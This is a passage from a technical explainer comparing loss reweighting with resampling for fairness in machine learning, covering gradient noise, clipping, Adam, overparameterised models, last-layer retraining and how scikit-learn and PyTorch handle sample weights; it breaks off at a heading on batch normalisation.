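The least noisy scheme draws each group in proportion to pⱼGⱼ and uses weights to restore the target shares. Drawing at the target shares is therefore best only when the gradients are equally large. In the 90/10 case with the minority's gradients a third as long as the majority's, reweighting alone and resampling alone are equally noisy. The best scheme there draws 75% of examples from the majority, with a weight of 0.67, and 25% from the minority, with a weight of 2. Its mean squared step is 20% smaller than that of either method alone. However, gradients change throughout training, and An and Ying concede that recalculating them for every example at every step takes a lot of computation.

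Salmani, Worah and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training* that loss weights and sampling rates should be set separately, because loss weights determine the training objective and sampling determines how noisy the steps are. They put a fixed number of examples from each source into every batch and recommend more from sources whose gradients vary more. In terms of the shares above, the best number of examples from group j is proportional to pⱼ times the standard deviation of the gradients within that group. To keep reweighing's target, one could use its cell shares in the loss and choose the batches by this rule alone.

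Results from language models also complicate the case for resampling. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Doubling the weight on mathematics raised the model's score from 27.7 to 38.6 on a school mathematics test and from 31.4 to 32.3 on a general knowledge test. Changing the mixture instead gave worse trade-offs between the two subjects, except at the settings that most favoured mathematics. They also prove, for a simple regression model with two kinds of data, that no mixture with one shared learning rate can beat the best separate learning rates on both kinds. But these language models read most of their data only once, so a larger share of mathematics means less general text. When a model goes through a fairness data set many times, it can draw one cell more often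 without leaving out examples from the others. Most of the paper's results also come from single runs.

### Learning rate and batch size

A larger batch or a lower learning rate can make up for the extra noise from weighting. In the continuous approximation that An and colleagues use, the variance of the noise is proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the batch size. If weighting has R times the variance of resampling, making batches R times as large or dividing the learning rate by R cancels the difference. Either way, the model has to process about R times as many examples for its parameters to move the same distance. If gradients are equally large and their average is close to zero, R is 1.07 for Adult, so weighted batches of 107 examples are about as noisy as batches of 100 drawn from the target. For 90/10 data with an even target, R is 2.78, and the weighted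 batches would need 278 examples.

Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026) prove a bound that suggests the same conclusion in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*. For well-behaved losses, the error after T steps is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the steps divided by √T, plus terms that do not depend on the sampling method. If the variance is R times as large, keeping the first term the same takes R times as many steps.

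Gradient noise also depends on how each batch is drawn. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues split the variance into a part from differences within groups and a part from differences between groups. A random batch of 32 from 90/10 data contains 3.2 minority examples on average, and 3% of batches contain none. This fluctuation creates noise even if all members of a group are identical. Fixing the number of examples from each group in every batch removes this noise. If each batch instead comes from a single group chosen at random, larger batches do not reduce the noise from differences between groups.

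Cairney-Leeming and colleagues fix the number of examples from each group in a batch only for their sampling method, which gives sampling an extra advantage in their comparison with weighting. Fixed numbers work equally well with weights, as Salmani and colleagues' scheme shows. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) criticizes weighting with equal numbers from each source because such batches do not contain more examples from the better sources. It associates the most severe noise with a different strategy, which combines variation between batches with weights that change during training.

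### Gradient clipping

Clipping shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length. Private training clips gradients to limit how much any one person's record can influence the model, then adds random noise to hide the influence that remains. Clipping an example's gradient after applying its weight can undo the weight. Suppose a gradient has length 1, the weight is 5 and the limit is 2. Clipping shortens the weighted gradient from 5 to 2, so the example counts only twice as much as it would unweighted.

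With clipping, the two methods therefore differ even on average. Resampling avoids this problem because it draws an example more often instead of scaling its gradient. However, drawing a person's data more often reveals more about that person, so Cairney-Leeming and colleagues lower the clipping limit for groups they sample more often.

They compared the two methods under the same privacy guarantee, adjusting the target during training to favour whichever group had the highest loss:

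| Data | Groups | Worst-group accuracy, weighting | Worst-group accuracy, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity photographs | Sex and blond hair | 28.3% | 64.4% |
| Bank account fraud | Fraud and age | 44.9% | 46.3% |
| Handwritten digits | Digit, with one made scarce | 62.8% | 75.2% |

The difference on the fraud data is within the variation between runs. The difference on the photographs is very large, but the clipping limits also differed, so the effect of sampling can't be isolated. Private training with neither correction reached only 16.7% on the photographs and 0.9% on the fraud data, so weighting still helped a lot.

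### Adaptive optimisers

Many neural networks train with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter. Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. *CreditFilter* (2026) proves that this cancels any constant that multiplies every gradient throughout training, provided there is no clipping and a small constant in Adam's formula is negligible. So Adam takes the same steps whether the weights sum to n or to 1. Changing the ratio between the groups' weights still changes the direction of the average gradient, and Adam does not correct for that.

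*Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) shows this in an experiment. A model was trained on three sources, and the loss on each grew with the scale of its data, so a larger scale acted like a larger weight. With Adam, the model reached a set error on the largest-scale source in about 10 steps, on the next in about 20 and on the smallest in about 105. With a loss that did not depend on scale, it reached that error on all three in about 10 steps.

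Adam does not remove the difference in noise either. Li and colleagues used it in their translation experiments, as did An and colleagues for the bank and housing data, and resampling performed better in all of them. Adam may even cause some of the delay with weights. Extra noise raises the average of the squared gradients, and Adam takes smaller steps when that average is larger. If noise makes up most of the gradient, a mean square R times as large shortens the average step by a factor of about √R. None of these experiments tested this explanation separately.

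Weights also seem to help less with Adam than with SGD when the aim is only to learn rare classes. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) tested weights on four problems in which some classes were much rarer than others. SGD did consistently better with weights inversely proportional to the square root of a class's share, although the loss sometimes spiked. Weights inversely proportional to the share itself helped on some problems and hurt on others. Weights did not improve Adam's results. However, the paper measured performance by the unweighted loss, in which each class counts in proportion to its original share. People who use weights for fairness want the model to do well on a different target, which training with Adam on the original data does not optimise. In models that can fit every example, weights may also stop mattering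 late in training with any optimiser.

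## What happens when the model can fit every training example?

Weights determine how much each training error counts, so they matter less once a model makes no errors. An overparameterised model has enough capacity to fit every training example, and after long training, models trained with very different example weights can make much the same predictions. Repeating examples has no lasting effect either, because the copies add no new people to the data. Dropping examples can still change the model, so the important choice for such models is whether to keep all the data, as weighting and oversampling both do, or drop some of it.

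Logistic regression cannot fit every training example in the Adult census data. It misclassifies about 15% of people however long it trains, so the example weights continue to affect the model. Weights lose their effect mainly with neural networks and with data sets that have more input variables than people.

### Six exam scores

Suppose an employer rejected the applicants with exam scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and hired those with 6 and 8. A logistic regression on the score x outputs the log-odds ax + b, where a is the slope, and accepts applicants who score above the boundary, where ax + b = 0. Any boundary between 4 and 6 classifies all six applicants correctly. Giving each hired applicant a weight of 2 makes the two hired applicants count as much in total as the four rejected ones.

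An applicant's margin m is the log-odds the model gives to the correct label. The log loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is close to e⁻ᵐ when m is large. Multiplying it by a weight w gives

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

so a weight of 2 has the same effect as reducing the margin by log 2, or 0.69. This matters a lot when margins are small. But when some boundary separates the two labels, a steeper slope always lowers the loss further. Training keeps raising the slope, and the margins grow without limit while log 2 stays at 0.69.

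At a steep slope, nearly all of the loss comes from the applicants who scored 4 and 6, because they are closest to the boundary. If their weights are w₄ and w₆, the best boundary for a given slope is approximately

5 − log(w₆ / w₄) / (2a)

With a weight of 2 on the hired applicants, the boundary is 4.93 at a slope of 5 and 4.993 at a slope of 50. With a weight of 100, it is 4.54 and 4.95 at the same slopes. As the slope increases, both boundaries approach 5, the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest example on each side.

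Including each hired applicant twice leaves that midpoint at 5. Undersampling keeps both hired applicants and two of the four rejected ones. Half of the possible samples include the rejected applicant who scored 4, and the boundary stays at 5. In the other half, the boundary moves to 4.5 if the highest remaining rejected score is 3, or to 4 if it is 2. Drawing one new training set with replacement, as Uniform Sampling does, can also leave out the applicant who scored 4 by chance and move the boundary.

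Undersampling usually moves the boundary in favor of the smaller class. The more rejected applicants there are, the higher the best score among them is likely to be, and the closer the boundary gets to the hired applicants. Dropping some of the rejected applicants tends to move the boundary back. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) similarly proves that cutting all cells to the same size lowers the worst cell's error for maximum-margin classifiers on heavy-tailed data, in which extreme values are fairly common.

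### Where training ends

The example is a case of a general theorem. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that gradient descent on unregularised logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin boundary whenever a linear boundary can separate the labels. It also showed that the approach is very slow, because the slope grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Halving a weight's remaining effect therefore means squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) extended the analysis to weighted training and showed that weights can change how fast a linear classifier approaches this boundary, but not the boundary itself.

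Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that the same holds when weights change during training, provided every weight settles at a value above zero. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) The result covers many methods that keep raising the weight of whichever group has the highest loss.

In a linear model trained with squared loss, each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters. If there are more parameters than examples and no input is a linear combination of the others, exactly one sum of such multiples, added to the starting parameters, fits every label. Any weighting that brings the training error to zero from the same start must therefore reach the same parameters, and the weights affect only the steps taken to get there. Zhai and colleagues demonstrated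 this by training a linear model with 784 inputs on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Unweighted training, fixed group weights and changing group weights all ended with the same parameters.

Nearly the same result can be proved for very wide neural networks with squared loss. The proof fails for unregularised networks with logistic loss because their parameters grow without limit, so the evidence for those networks is experimental.

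### Cats, dogs and paraphrases

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a neural network on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs. They used 17 weightings, ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the share of test images the network labelled as dogs depended strongly on the weights. After 1,000 epochs, that share had no clear relationship to the weights.

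The networks also gave most individual images the same label. For each of the 17 weightings, a majority vote over nine runs decided the label of each test image. On average, 82% of the weightings gave an image the same label. Runs that differed only in their random starting point gave the same label 78% of the time. Voting removes some of the randomness, which raises the first figure, but changing the weights clearly made little difference by the end of training. The results were similar when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, since the network could memorise the wrong labels too.

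Removing some of the cats or dogs from the training set made the network label more test images as the larger class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance.

The effect of weights can take a long time to fade. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning. People normally fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but models with extreme weights took more than 100 to settle. Ordinary fine-tuning would have stopped while the weights still had an effect.

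### Blond men and birds on the wrong background

Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes. For fairness, what matters more is how a model treats a small cell that goes against the pattern in the data. Researchers often study this with two sets of photographs. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity is blond, and few of the blond people are men. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the birds appear on a matching background. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, give the cell sizes, though for Waterbirds they seem to have swapped the names of both the birds and the backgrounds, which the table below corrects. The last column shows the weight that would make all four cells count equally:

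| Data set | Cell | Training examples | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond women | 22,880 | 1.8 |
| CelebA | Blond men | 1,387 | 29 |
| CelebA | Other women | 71,629 | 0.57 |
| CelebA | Other men | 66,874 | 0.61 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1.1 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 21 |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.5 |

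Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained models of many sizes with weights of this kind in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020). On CelebA, the smallest network could not fit all the training data and had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%. Large networks fitted all of it, and their worst-group accuracy fell below 40%, although their average accuracy was higher. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group accuracy of 73.4%, while models that fitted all the training data reached at most 57.6%.

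Undersampling every cell to the size of the smallest reversed the effect of model size. It kept only 3.4% of CelebA, but a large network trained on that subset had a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%. Its average accuracy was 88.9%, about the same as the small network's after weighted training on all the data.

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models tend towards whichever solution requires memorising the fewest examples. In Waterbirds, the background gives the right answer for 4,555 of the 4,795 photographs, so a model that relies on it has to memorise the other 240. Suppose the bird's visible features give the right answer 80% of the time. A model that relies on them has to memorise about 960 photographs, so relying on the background requires less memorising. Undersampling leaves 224 photographs, 56 in each cell. The background is wrong for 112 of these and the bird's features for about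 45, so relying on the bird now requires less memorising. Reweighting doesn't change the number of exceptions, so relying on the background still requires less memorising than relying on the bird.

Simulations support this explanation. With 3,000 artificial examples, larger models were less accurate on the worst group when the misleading feature matched the label 90% of the time, but more accurate when it matched only half of the time. Sagawa and colleagues also prove that a maximum-margin classifier can misclassify at least two thirds of the worst group. The proof requires about 2,000 examples that fit the pattern for every one that does not, a far higher ratio than in either set of photographs, so it shows only that the mechanism is possible.

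### When tuning hides the difference

Idrissi and colleagues found a much smaller gap between keeping and dropping data. They started from pretrained networks and tried 50 combinations of settings for each method, choosing the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data. They also added two text data sets. MultiNLI has 206,175 sentence pairs, and the task is to tell whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Negation words are a misleading clue in this task. The smallest cell has 1,521 pairs. CivilComments has 269,038 online comments to classify as toxic or not, grouped by whether they mention identities such as race or religion. Its smallest cell has 12,731.

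The method they call reweighting draws batches with unequal probabilities, which is oversampling in the terms used here. They did not test fixed weights in the loss. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Oversampling, equal cells | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Undersampling, equal cells | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
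| Oversampling, equal labels | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Undersampling, equal labels | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% |

With equal cells, the two methods are within 1.5 points of each other on every data set, about as much as results vary between runs. But when Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy across the four data sets fell by 12 points with oversampling and by 1.5 points with undersampling. Undersampling was also faster, taking 5 minutes per epoch instead of 33.

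They suggest that early stopping makes oversampling resemble undersampling, because training stops before the model has seen most of the examples in the large cells. They calculate that the best model on CelebA had seen only 44% of the majority examples after three epochs, but 44% is the figure for one epoch, and three would give about 83%. According to their table of settings, this model stopped after about six epochs, which gives 97%. Early stopping certainly helped on CelebA, but it can't be because the model hadn't seen most of the majority examples.

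Undersampling to equalise only the labels did worse than no correction on three of the four data sets. It can shrink a cell that was already small. In Waterbirds, cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds reduces the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* identifies this loss as the main danger of the method. In CelebA, the only very small cell is blond men. Blond is the rarer label, so undersampling the other label removes none of them.

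### Restoring the effect of weights

Early stopping ends training while the margins are still small enough for weights to matter. In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, the best oversampled models stopped after about 6 of 60 epochs on CelebA and 3 of 360 on Waterbirds. Choosing when to stop requires validation data with a known group for each example. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 17 points with oversampling and by 10 with undersampling.

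Regularisation can stop the slope from growing. In the exam-score example, a weight of 2 moves the boundary by 0.07 if the penalty holds the slope at 5, and by half as much if it holds the slope at 10. The effect of a weight therefore depends on the penalty, and Byrd and Lipton object that nobody knows how to choose a penalty that produces the intended effect. In their experiments, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters restored some of the weights' effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not. They expected this because dropout does not penalise large parameters.

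A weak penalty is not enough, because regularisation must make the fit to the training data noticeably worse before weights make a lasting difference. Zhai and colleagues prove for wide networks with squared loss that if the average training loss ends up below ε, the weighted model's predictions differ from those of an unweighted, unregularised model by at most a constant times √ε. With the six digits, all three methods reached the same solution under a penalty of 0.1 but different solutions under a penalty of 10.

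One can also change the loss. Weights fade under the log loss because they shift the margin by a fixed amount, log w. Zhai and colleagues describe a replacement that falls as a power of the margin. If the loss is 1/m for large margins, then

w × (1/m) = 1 / (m/w)

and a weight of 2 has the same effect as halving the margin, however large the margin is. With the six exam scores, this loss puts the best boundary at about 5.07 without weights and at 4.87 with a weight of 2 on the hired applicants. The difference does not shrink as the slope increases.

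Other methods change the model's outputs inside the log loss to give small classes larger margins. Adding a constant to a class's output has the same weakness as weighting, because the constant becomes negligible as the outputs grow, but dividing the output by a constant has a lasting effect. These methods use the same training examples as weighting, so they offer an alternative to dropping data when a model fits every example.

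### Fine-tuning pretrained models

Most people now start from a pretrained model. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* fine-tuned such models until they fitted almost all of the training data, which took about three times as many steps as usual on CelebA. As the previous section described, worst-group accuracy then collapsed on CelebA and CivilComments with both oversampling in batches and weighting. The paper attributes this to overfitting, since oversampling shows the model the few examples in the smallest cell far more often than any others, and weighting makes each of them count far more in the loss.

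It also proposes a compromise for equalising labels. CivilComments has almost eight non-toxic comments for every toxic one. The method drops non-toxic comments until there are three for each toxic one, then draws batches with equal numbers of both on average. Each toxic comment is then drawn three times as often as a non-toxic one, instead of almost eight times. This gave a worst-group accuracy of 77.6%, better than undersampling, oversampling or weighting alone. On Waterbirds, a ratio of two to one gave 81.1%, and on CelebA, plain undersampling was best, with 74.1%.

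The paper partly disagrees with Sagawa and colleagues about model size. Among models that could fit all the training data, larger pretrained models improved worst-group accuracy by up to 12 points, but only when the labels were balanced with a suitable method. Without balancing, or with the wrong method, larger models did no better or did worse. The largest of these models had 101 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, so it is unclear how much of this applies to today's large language models.

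Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, repeated the comparison, balancing cells instead of labels. Oversampling and weighting again collapsed on CelebA and CivilComments. Weighting also collapsed on MultiNLI and declined slightly on Waterbirds. Undersampling did not collapse on any of the four datasets.

They also give a reason to doubt that the margin theorem explains these collapses. They trained only the last layer of a network, which is a logistic regression on the features that the earlier layers compute, and compared it with the maximum-margin solution. The layer had still not converged after ten times the usual number of steps. The smallest margin in a group also predicted accuracy on that group poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53. Memorising a few heavily used examples seems a likelier cause of the collapses,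 although nobody has tested the two explanations against each other.

### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining trains a whole network normally, then replaces its final layer with a new one fitted on held-out data. Only the new layer needs the fairness correction. *When resampling/reweighting improves feature learning in imbalanced classification?* (Obuchi and Tanaka, 2024) gives some theoretical support for leaving the earlier layers uncorrected. In its model, two classes form equally wide clusters and the boundary is halfway between them. The direction that best separates the clusters is then easiest to learn without reweighting or resampling, however unequal the classes are. The derivation uses a non-rigorous method from physics, but numerical experiments agree with it.

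Hill and colleagues found that retraining helps when the cells are closer in size in the held-out data than in the original training data, and does little otherwise. They also found that on CelebA, undersampling the held-out data to make the cells equal consistently gave higher worst-group accuracy than oversampling or weighting it.

In June 2025, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, in *Thumb on the Scale*, reached a different conclusion about undersampling. They analysed a last layer that has fewer inputs than training examples and cannot fit all of them. The two classes form normally distributed clusters of equal width, and the model uses squared loss. If p is the minority's share of the examples and r is the number of inputs divided by the number of examples, the two classes have equal error rates when each minority example has the weight

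(1 − p)/p + [ (1 − p)/p − 1 ] × r / (2p − r)

The first term is the usual weight, which gives both classes the same total weight. The rest corrects for limited data and disappears as r approaches zero. If the minority class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per input, the usual weight is 4 and the formula gives 7.

Their equations also give the error rates. The following table shows the error in the worse-off class when the minority makes up 20% of the data and the centres of the clusters are four standard deviations apart:

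| Examples per input | Usual weight of 4 | Weight from the formula | Undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5% | 2.5% (weight 4.2) | 2.6% |
| 5 | 5.7% | 5.5% (weight 7) | 9.1% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 9.6% (weight 19) | 22.9% |

With plenty of data, the three methods perform almost equally well. When data are scarce, undersampling is much worse because it discards 60% of the examples, which leaves only 1.2 per input in the last row. Most of the advantage over undersampling comes from keeping the data, since even the usual weight does far better.

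Stromberg and colleagues prove that their weight is the best one if raising the weight always lowers the minority's error. That condition fails in the last row, where the minority's error rises from 8.7% with a weight of 4 to 9.6% with a weight of 19. The formula equalises the errors there partly by raising the error for both classes.

They tested the formula on photographs but compared only different weights, so the result about undersampling is theoretical. One task was to recognise straight hair in CelebA, which 21% of the people have. They estimated that the last layer made effective use of only three features. With 20 photographs for retraining, the formula's weight of about 5.3 gave a much lower worst-class error than the usual weight of 3.8. With 1,000 photographs, the two weights are almost the same, and neither was the best.

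These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to. The large networks of Sagawa and colleagues fitted every training example, so the example weights had no errors to balance between groups. The last layer that Stromberg and colleagues analysed always makes some errors, and the example weights determine which class has more of them. Their clusters also contain no misleading feature like the background in Waterbirds. Undersampling the larger class in their model therefore only loses information, whereas in Waterbirds it also removes many of the photographs that make the background look reliable. This difference may also explain why undersampling worked best for Hill and colleagues on CelebA, where sex is a misleading clue to hair colour.

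The formula stops working when r reaches 2p, where an undersampled data set would have as many examples as inputs. For larger r, no weight equalises the two error rates in this model, and the minority's error stays higher. Once there are more inputs than training examples, the last layer can fit every example. Stromberg and colleagues accept the earlier finding that undersampling helps in that case and weights do not.

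## Which learners and libraries treat a weight as a copy?

A learner has repetition equivalence if giving an example a weight of k has the same effect as including k copies of it. Logistic regression has this property in theory, but a particular implementation may not. Implementations also count rows, apply penalties and rescale variables, and any of these steps can break the equivalence even when the number of copies of each example exactly equals its weight.

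The library scikit-learn supplies many of Python's standard learners. Its *Glossary of Common Terms and API Elements* describes using whole-number weights as "like duplicating each data point as many times as the weight value". The same entry warns that, as of version 1.8, some of the library's learners do not implement this correctly, and it refers to issue 16298 on the developers' tracker for the remaining discrepancies. Version 1.9, from June 2026, fixed several of these discrepancies, but the warning is still there.

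### A test anyone can run

To test whether a learner treats a weight as a copy, one can train it twice. The first run gives each training row a random whole-number weight from 0 to 4. The second run uses no weights, but repeats each row as many times as its weight in the first run and leaves out rows with a weight of 0. The learner passes the test if the two models give the same people the same predicted probabilities, up to rounding error. For the ten job applicants, the first run can use reweighing's weights multiplied by 12, and the second can use the 120-row data set of copies.

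For most learners that accept weights, scikit-learn's own tests check whether a weight has the same effect as copies. The file instance_generator.py in the library's test code lists the learners that the developers expect to fail, and this list changes with the code. Even ordinary linear regression was on it until recently, when Grisel (2024) removed it in *TST remove `xfail` marker for `check_sample_weight_equivalence_on_dense_data` and `LinearRegression`*. Running the test on one's own learner and settings is safer than relying on the list, because some settings break the equivalence in a learner that otherwise passes.

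Learners that use randomness, such as random forests, need more runs because their predictions change slightly with the random seed. Using the same seed for both data sets does not help, because the same random numbers pick different people from 10 rows than from 120. According to the glossary, equivalence holds only on average for these learners.

One could train 200 forests with weights and 200 with copies, each with its own seed, and compare the two sets of predictions for each test person. If a person's prediction has a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.005, so a true difference of 0.02 would be easy to detect. The spread of the predictions also matters, because two versions of a learner can have the same average prediction while one varies much more. With hundreds of test people, about one in twenty will show a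 significant difference at the usual 5% level by chance.

### Settings that count rows

Decision trees have a setting, min_samples_leaf, for the smallest number of training examples allowed in a leaf (a final group of examples that all get the same prediction). It counts rows and ignores weights. Another setting, min_weight_fraction_leaf, requires each leaf to hold a given fraction of the total weight. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* recommends weight-based settings like this one for weighted data.

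The difference affects the people whom the weights should help. Suppose a tree trained on the Adult census data needs at least 20 rows in each leaf, and ten high-income women share an unusual occupation. Reweighing gives each woman a weight of 2.19, so their total weight is about 22, but the weighted tree still counts ten rows and cannot give them a leaf of their own. A resampled data set contains about 22 rows for them, which is enough. High-income men have a weight of 0.79, so 24 of them can form a leaf in the weighted tree, but resampling leaves only about 19 rows, which is too few. Setting min_weight_fraction_leaf to 20/48,842, or about 0.00041, applies the same limit to weights and copies.

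In scikit-learn, min_samples_leaf can also be a fraction of the number of rows. At 0.1, a leaf needs at least one row with the ten weighted applicants and at least 12 rows with the 120 copies. A hired man, who has nine copies, can therefore have his own leaf in the weighted data but not in the copied data.

The problem does not arise with the default limits of one row per leaf and two rows per split, because copies of one person are identical and no split can separate them. People usually raise these limits to prevent overfitting, so a tree that passes the test with its defaults can fail it after tuning.

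### Forests that resample by themselves

Up to version 1.8, scikit-learn drew the rows for each tree of a random forest with equal probability, then multiplied each row's weight by the number of times the row was drawn. Since scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026), it has used the weights to draw the rows. In the code, each row's drawing probability is its weight divided by the sum of the weights. scikit-learn's *Version 1.8* (2025) had already made this change for bagging. Someone who passes reweighing's weights to a random forest in version 1.9 is therefore resampling.

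Each person has the same average influence in both versions, but how much that influence varies between trees differs. With ten applicants, the old method left the only rejected man out of 35% of the trees and counted him twice each time it drew him. The new method leaves him out of only 11% and counts him once per draw. Rerunning an older experiment with weighted forests in the new version is therefore likely to produce somewhat different trees.

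The new forests still fail the test with their default settings. Each tree draws as many rows as the data set has, whatever the weights are, so it makes 10 draws for the weighted applicants and 120 for the copies. With 120 draws, almost every tree includes all ten people, so the trees resemble one another more than with 10. Setting the number of draws explicitly with max_samples removes this difference.

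If max_samples is a fraction, the library now multiplies it by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of rows. This makes no difference with Reweighing, because its weights sum to the number of rows. But if someone has rescaled the weights to sum to 1 and sets max_samples to 0.8, the product is only 0.8, which is less than one row per tree.

Version 1.9 also changed histogram gradient boosting, which saves time by sorting each variable's values into bins and considering splits only between bins. In the earlier example, the employer rejected the applicants with exam scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and hired those with 6 and 8. If there are only two bins and no weights, the edge between the bins is the median, 3.5, which puts a rejected applicant in the same bin as the hired ones. If each hired applicant appears twice, the median is 5 and the split separates the two groups. A program that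 ignores weights when it sets the edge would still use 3.5, and applying the weights in later steps could not correct this. The new version uses weighted quantiles, which give an edge of 5 whether the hired applicants are duplicated or given a weight of 2. Real applications have many more bins, so the effect is usually much smaller.

One discrepancy remains in the new version. It places bin edges at weighted quantiles if the user passes weights, but halfway between neighbouring values if the user passes none and the variable has few distinct values. A fair test of this learner should therefore give every copied row an explicit weight of 1.

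### Penalties and the total weight

In 2019, scikit-learn's developers discussed how weights should interact with regularisation, in a thread available as Lightrun's *RFC Sample weight invariance properties*. They compared three objectives that differ only in how they scale the losses before adding the penalty: the sum of the weighted losses, that sum divided by the number of rows, and that sum divided by the total weight.

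The model from earlier that outputs a single number θ for everybody, with squared error as the loss and λθ² as the penalty, shows the consequences. With λ = 1, the ten applicants give these values of θ:

| Weighted losses are | Reweighing's weights | The same weights times 12 | 120 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added up | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Divided by the number of rows | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Divided by the total weight | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

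Repetition equivalence requires the last two columns to agree, which they do in the first and third rows. Only the third row is also unaffected by multiplying every weight by 12. Dividing by the number of training rows has neither property, but it is harmless for reweighing's own weights because they sum to that number.

The developers disagreed about whether multiplying all the weights by a constant should have no effect. The argument in favour is that if weights also change the strength of the regularisation, someone who finds that a weighted model does better can't tell whether the weights or the weaker penalty caused the improvement.

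FairBalance's weights sum to 20 for the ten applicants, twice the sum of reweighing's. In a learner that adds up the losses, switching from reweighing to FairBalance therefore changes the fairness target and also weakens the penalty, as halving λ would. Logistic regression was one of these learners in the 2019 discussion. Support vector machines behave similarly. In scikit-learn's *SVM* example, the weights rescale C, which controls how much training errors count against simplicity. Dividing FairBalance's weights by 2 removes the difference in penalty when comparing the two targets.

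### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training data and predicts the majority label among the k stored examples most similar to the new one. The scikit-learn version does not accept example weights, and passing reweighing's weights to its training method causes an error. Its "weights" setting only determines whether closer neighbours get a larger vote. A script that compares many learners may avoid the error by passing weights only to those that accept them, but the "reweighed" nearest-neighbour model is then identical to the uncorrected one.

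That would explain why reweighing did not help nearest neighbours in *Comprehensive Validation on Reweighting Samples for Bias Mitigation via AIF360* by Blow and colleagues (2023), if they used a classifier of this kind. The result would then come from the software and would not show that fairness corrections fail for nearest-neighbour methods.

Copies do affect nearest neighbours, but not in the way a weight would. Suppose k is 5 and a new applicant's five nearest neighbours are three hired men, the rejected man and a rejected woman. The ordinary vote is three to two for hiring. With reweighing's weights applied, the vote would be 2.67 to 2.25 against. In the data set with 120 copies, the five nearest rows are all copies of the most similar person, so that person's label alone determines the prediction. Including every copy of all five neighbours would require raising k to 59. The vote would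 then be 32 to 27 against hiring, the same ratio as the weighted vote. Uniform Sampling makes far fewer copies, so the distortion is smaller, but k may still need retuning after resampling.

### PyTorch's loss and its sampler

PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, has tools for both methods. Its cross-entropy loss, a version of the log loss for any number of classes, accepts a weight for each class. By default, it divides the weighted losses in a batch by the sum of the weights in that batch:

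batch loss = (w₁ℓ₁ + … + w_Bℓ_B) / (w₁ + … + w_B)

Suppose the weighted sum of the losses in a batch is divided by the sum of the weights in that batch. If one batch contains all the data, this gives the ordinary weighted average, and a weight is equivalent to copies. With small batches, weights and copies are not equivalent, even on average. In a batch of one example, the weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so it has no effect.

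In data split 90/10 between two classes, weights may be set to give each class half of the influence. The rarer class's average share of the loss weight then depends on the batch size. It is 10% with one example per batch, 17% with two, 38% with ten and 49% with 100. A batch with no examples of the rarer class counts as much as any other batch, although its total weight is much lower. With batches of 100 the error hardly matters here, but it would be larger if the class were rarer still.

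Reweighing also needs a different weight for each combination of group and label, which class weights cannot express. The usual solution is to have PyTorch return a separate loss for each example, multiply each loss by its example's weight, and take the plain mean. This divides by the number of examples in the batch, so the average step is correct at any batch size. PyTorch's loss for two classes, BCEWithLogitsLoss, accepts example weights directly and also divides by the number of examples by default, so two PyTorch losses can respond differently to the same weights.

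WeightedRandomSampler resamples the data without changing the loss. It takes one weight per example and draws row numbers for the batches in proportion to those weights, with replacement by default. The user also sets the number of draws per epoch, so an epoch need not be longer than it would be with a weighted loss.

### Batch normalisation

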